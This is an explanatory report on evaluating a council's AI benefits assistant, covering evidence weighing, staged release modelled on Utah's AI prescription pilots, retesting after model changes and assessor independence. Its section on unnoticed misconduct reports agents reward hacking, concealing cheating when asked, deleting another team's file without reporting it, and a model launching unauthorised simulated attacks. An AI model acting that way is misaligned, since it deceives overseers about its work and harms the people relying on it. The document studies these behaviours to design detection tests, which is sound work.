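All figures below are invented. Most come from the earlier examples. The new ones are the size of the usability test (200 tenants), the caseworkers' survey answers, the number of times the advice in the log was right, and the five confirmed cases of harm.

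| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Verdict and strength | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public answers: 85% leave with the correct next step | Tenants rate their trust at 5.7 out of 7 | 70% of 200 tenants wrote down the correct step | False; strong evidence | 180 of 200 tenants succeed in a new test, and 180 of another 200 who write in a second language |
| Wrong advice: caseworkers reject 90% | 50 of 60 caseworkers say they always check the advice | They rejected 37% in the test with seeded errors and 60% in the live log, and copied a quarter of all advice unread | False; strong evidence | Caseworkers reject 192 of 200 wrong pieces in live use |
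| Right advice: caseworkers follow 95% | They followed 920 of 950 right pieces in the live log (97%) | They followed 93% in the test, a shortfall that could be due to chance | Probably true; fairly strong evidence | Caseworkers begin to override right advice after a redesign |
| Harm: no more than 12 conversations in three months | Five confirmed cases | Tenants don't report every case | Undecided; weak evidence | 13 confirmed cases would refute it |

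The second and third rows fit together, because caseworkers accept nearly all the advice they get.

The table also shows a gap in the claims. The harm claim covers only public conversations, so it leaves out the 47 letters with the wrong deadline, which came from the caseworkers' side of the assistant. The council should add a claim about harm through letters, but it shouldn't loosen any threshold the assistant has just missed.

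### Which evidence should prevail

A finding supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the finding if the claim is true ÷ chance of the finding if it is false

A finding with a ratio near 1 should hardly change anyone's mind. The trust ratings are an example. They rose slightly in the month when the assistant's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, so a high rating is about as likely for a bad assistant as for a good one.

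The log is far more informative. Caseworkers overrode 30 of 50 wrong pieces of advice. That result is over a million times as likely if their true override rate for wrong advice is 60% as it is if the rate is 90%.

How much weight the five confirmed cases of harm deserve depends on how many cases go unreported. If the council hears of one harmful conversation in five, it is nearly four times as likely to confirm exactly five cases when there are 25 harmful conversations as when there are the permitted 12. On that assumption, even this few cases count slightly against the claim.

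Evidence should also count for more when it comes from the conditions named in the claim. The live log is better evidence of the rejection rate than the test with seeded errors, because the test included far more wrong advice than caseworkers see in the office and made them decide before seeing the advice. The test is better evidence of how often caseworkers abandoned a right answer because of the advice. The council doesn't need to determine whether the true rejection rate is nearer 37% or 60%, since both are far below 90%.

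The council shouldn't average the results, because a high trust score could then make up for wrong decisions. Trust of 81% (5.7 out of 7), tenants' success of 70%, and rates of 60% for wrong advice and 97% for right advice average 77%, which looks respectable.

Survey answers should still prevail on matters that only tenants can know, such as whether they are afraid to use the assistant.

### Why the council should restrict the assistant

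Two of the four claims are false, so the council can't release the assistant as it is. But withdrawing it would probably lead to more mistakes by caseworkers. In the test with seeded errors, they were right in 65% of cases on their own and 76% with the assistant's advice, even though 30% of the advice was wrong. Those cases may have been harder than everyday ones.

The evidence therefore favours restricted use. The assistant should advise caseworkers only on ordinary tenancies, where it makes fewer mistakes, and only after they have recorded their own decision. The public chatbot can keep explaining the rules and giving opening hours, but when tenants ask whether to claim, what to report or by when, it should refer them to a benefits officer.

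The council should withdraw the public chatbot if there are more than 12 confirmed cases of harm in three months despite these limits. It should withdraw the whole assistant if the provider refuses access to the logs, because nobody could then check whether the limits work.

### Staged release in Utah

A restricted product can return to wider use in stages. Utah is trying this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

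According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the second stage covers 500 patients and has daily reviews. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments and doesn't offer oral medicines or treat severe acne. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

Utah had already let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards (Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*).

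The table applies the rule of three to both pilots. It assumes that patients are independent and that doctors recognise every harmful prescription.

| Patients reviewed | Upper bound on the rate of harm, if doctors find none | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% | 10% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first stage) | 1.2% | 22% |
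| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two stages) | 0.24% | 71% |

A hundred patients are enough to reveal a common fault, such as the system repeatedly recommending a treatment for the wrong skin type, but not to rule out rare harm. The early stages still limit how many people a fault can affect, and smaller numbers of patients are easier to justify for acne creams than for diabetes or depression drugs.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. If that rate holds, up to 16 of the 400 patients numbered 101 to 500 could receive a treatment that the reviewing doctor would not have chosen. Many of those disagreements may be harmless. But agreement can also hide mistakes, because a doctor who has approved many sensible prescriptions in a row may start to click "approve" as quickly as the council's caseworkers do. Nolla could check whether doctors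 catch mistakes by planting a few wrong recommendations in the first stage and stopping them before they reach patients.

Weekly samples are slower to catch faults. In an invented example, doctors check 50 of 1,000 prescriptions each week, and a new fault affects 1% of the 1,000. The sample has about a 40% chance of including a faulty prescription in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. By then, 40 patients have received a faulty prescription.

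About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the pilot was still in its first stage and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential weaknesses. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. A low incident count in the first stage is evidence about the system and its doctors together, since a doctor had to authorise every request.

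The state's permission doesn't certify the system either. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made with Nolla's operators, relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that this is not an endorsement. It also forbids the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, which leaves open whether the system needs approval as a medical device.

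### A staged return for the benefits assistant

The council can set its stages by working back from the claim about wrong advice (all figures invented). In the first month, each of the 60 caseworkers gets advice on three ordinary tenancies a day, which makes 180 pieces of advice a day. A benefits officer checks each piece before the letter goes out. Each check takes five minutes, so the checks take 15 hours a day and the council needs at least two officers.

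After 22 working days they will have checked about 4,000 pieces of advice. If 5% are wrong, caseworkers will have had 200 pieces of wrong advice to reject. The assistant moves to the second stage only if caseworkers rejected at least 192 of those before the officer stepped in. That would put the true rejection rate above 90%, even allowing for the similarity between decisions by the same person.

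In the second stage, caseworkers get advice on all ordinary tenancies, and officers check 100 random pieces of advice a day within one working day. In the third, officers check 100 a week. If the rejection rate clearly falls below 90%, the assistant returns to the previous stage. Advice on self-employed claims has to start again from the first stage once the provider has repaired it.

Moving to the next stage requires good results as well as a certain number of cases. The council also needs to keep measuring, because caseworkers may read more or less carefully once officers stop checking everything.

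### What to repeat when the model changes

A new model can invalidate much of this evidence. At the National Academies workshop, Bakul Patel described a US Food and Drug Administration proposal for reviewers to assess higher-risk AI products before they reach the market and again after modifications, with constant monitoring in between. The council can choose its tests based on what changed.

| What changed | What to repeat |
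|---|---|
| The model | The fixed question set in several wordings, simulated conversations, the test with seeded errors, and a usability test before tenants get the new version |
| Instructions or source documents | Questions on the affected subjects, and a search for outdated documents |
| The caseworkers' panel or the style of the answers | An expert review of the changed screens, and the test with seeded errors |
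| Staff or workload | Field observation, and a review of wrong advice in the log |

Even a more accurate model needs the test with seeded errors, because caseworkers may check less when mistakes are rare. In an invented example, accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, but the share of wrong advice that caseworkers reject falls from 60% to 20%. With 1,200 pieces of advice a day, the number of wrong pieces they follow falls only from 24 to about 19.

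Newer models can also behave worse in particular ways. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result shows what the model attempts without them.

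### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining several methods in one programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, to which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST tested them in three scenarios (TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder) and at three levels. Model testing checks whether an application does what its makers claim. In red teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. Field testing examines what happens when people use it normally.

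Professional assessors annotated the conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires about them. NIST then combined the two kinds of data in "measurement trees", which merge detailed scores into broader ones step by step. NIST (2025) concludes that all three levels of testing can supply both expert judgements and users' perceptions. This shows that the procedure is workable, but seven applications are too few to establish that a good score predicts less harm in use.

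The council can easily copy one part of the design by storing each tenant's trust rating from a usability test beside the benefits officer's verdict on the same answer. The council can't leave the decision to the scores, however. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that ARIA isn't a certification programme, and that later versions will let agencies adjust the scores to their own risk tolerance.

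### Misconduct that users don't notice

All six methods can miss a fault that leaves no visible sign. Suppose the provider turns the assistant into an agent that checks claimants' documents and moves claims to the next stage. If the agent marks "income checked" without opening the payslips, the caseworker sees a finished task. She has nothing to reject or report, and she may rate the agent highly for its speed. The audit trail would show that the agent never opened the payslips, but only to someone who thought to look.

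Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent passes a task's checks while violating the task's purpose. Asking the agent whether it did this isn't a dependable safeguard. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in an AI Security Institute test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Users' reports are also a poor guide to how common each problem is. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Reward hacking may be rarer, but it may also be underreported, because people are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a skipped check.

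Tests designed to catch cheating find much more of it in some models than in others. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one run in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

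| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters a great deal. But these figures don't predict how often an agent would cheat in the council's office, because the scenarios offer opportunities to cheat that may be rare there and the estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average of 4% could mean that an agent cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario out of 25. If that one scenario resembled a benefits claim, the average would understate the risk to the council.

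The council therefore needs a behavioural test of its own product. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, who can miss cheating. On a separate copy of the claims system, the council could add a command that marks documents as checked without opening them, tell the agent to check each document, and count how often it uses the command. Three hundred runs without cheating would put the upper bound on the rate at which the agent takes that shortcut at 1%. The test resembles the one with seeded errors, but it measures the agent's behaviour instead of the caseworker's.

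### Who should judge

Sceptics doubt that companies will keep doing these assessments. Software teams compete on speed, and when a release is late, they can easily treat another month of testing as optional. Companies that do keep testing may judge their own products too leniently. To address these problems, Ben Shneiderman argues that companies should publish annual safety reports with standard measures and submit to independent oversight.

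Lawyers use search software to find relevant documents for court cases. At the National Academies workshop, Nico Economou of the company H5 said that operators of this software typically overestimated its accuracy, compared with what NIST measured. The operators could have made this mistake honestly, and it took an outside test to reveal it.

OpenAI's failure to report some of its agents' break-ins supports the sceptics. The AI Security Institute's report on GPT-6 Astra is evidence for Shneiderman's view, because a government body tested the model before its release and published an unfavourable result.

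Private evaluators are harder to assess, since many have ties to the companies they judge. Gray Swan, according to Faisal, funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control. Disclosing such ties doesn't remove them, but it lets readers take them into account.

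Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, an independence standard that a group of evaluators wrote for themselves. Its checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs or pending offers. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also argues that evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access to future models. These concerns make the label "independent" a weaker reason to believe an evaluation, though they don't prove that any particular evaluation was wrong.

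Public overseers can have mixed motives too. Utah's AI office exists partly to help companies try new products. When the state's medical board raised concerns about Doctronic, the office defended the agreement in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). A second body with different priorities at least made the disagreement public.

The council isn't neutral either, because the managers who bought the assistant will want it to succeed. Those managers shouldn't choose the assessor or make the final decision. The assessor should disclose any work for the provider or its competitors in the past four years, and any job offers. The fee should be the same whatever the result, and the contract should guarantee the assessor access to the logs and the right to publish. A tenants' organisation and a benefits officer from another council could then review the verdict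 on each claim.

Annual safety reports would be too infrequent for a product whose model changes several times a year. The council should publish its table of claims after each model change, including the results that count against the assistant.
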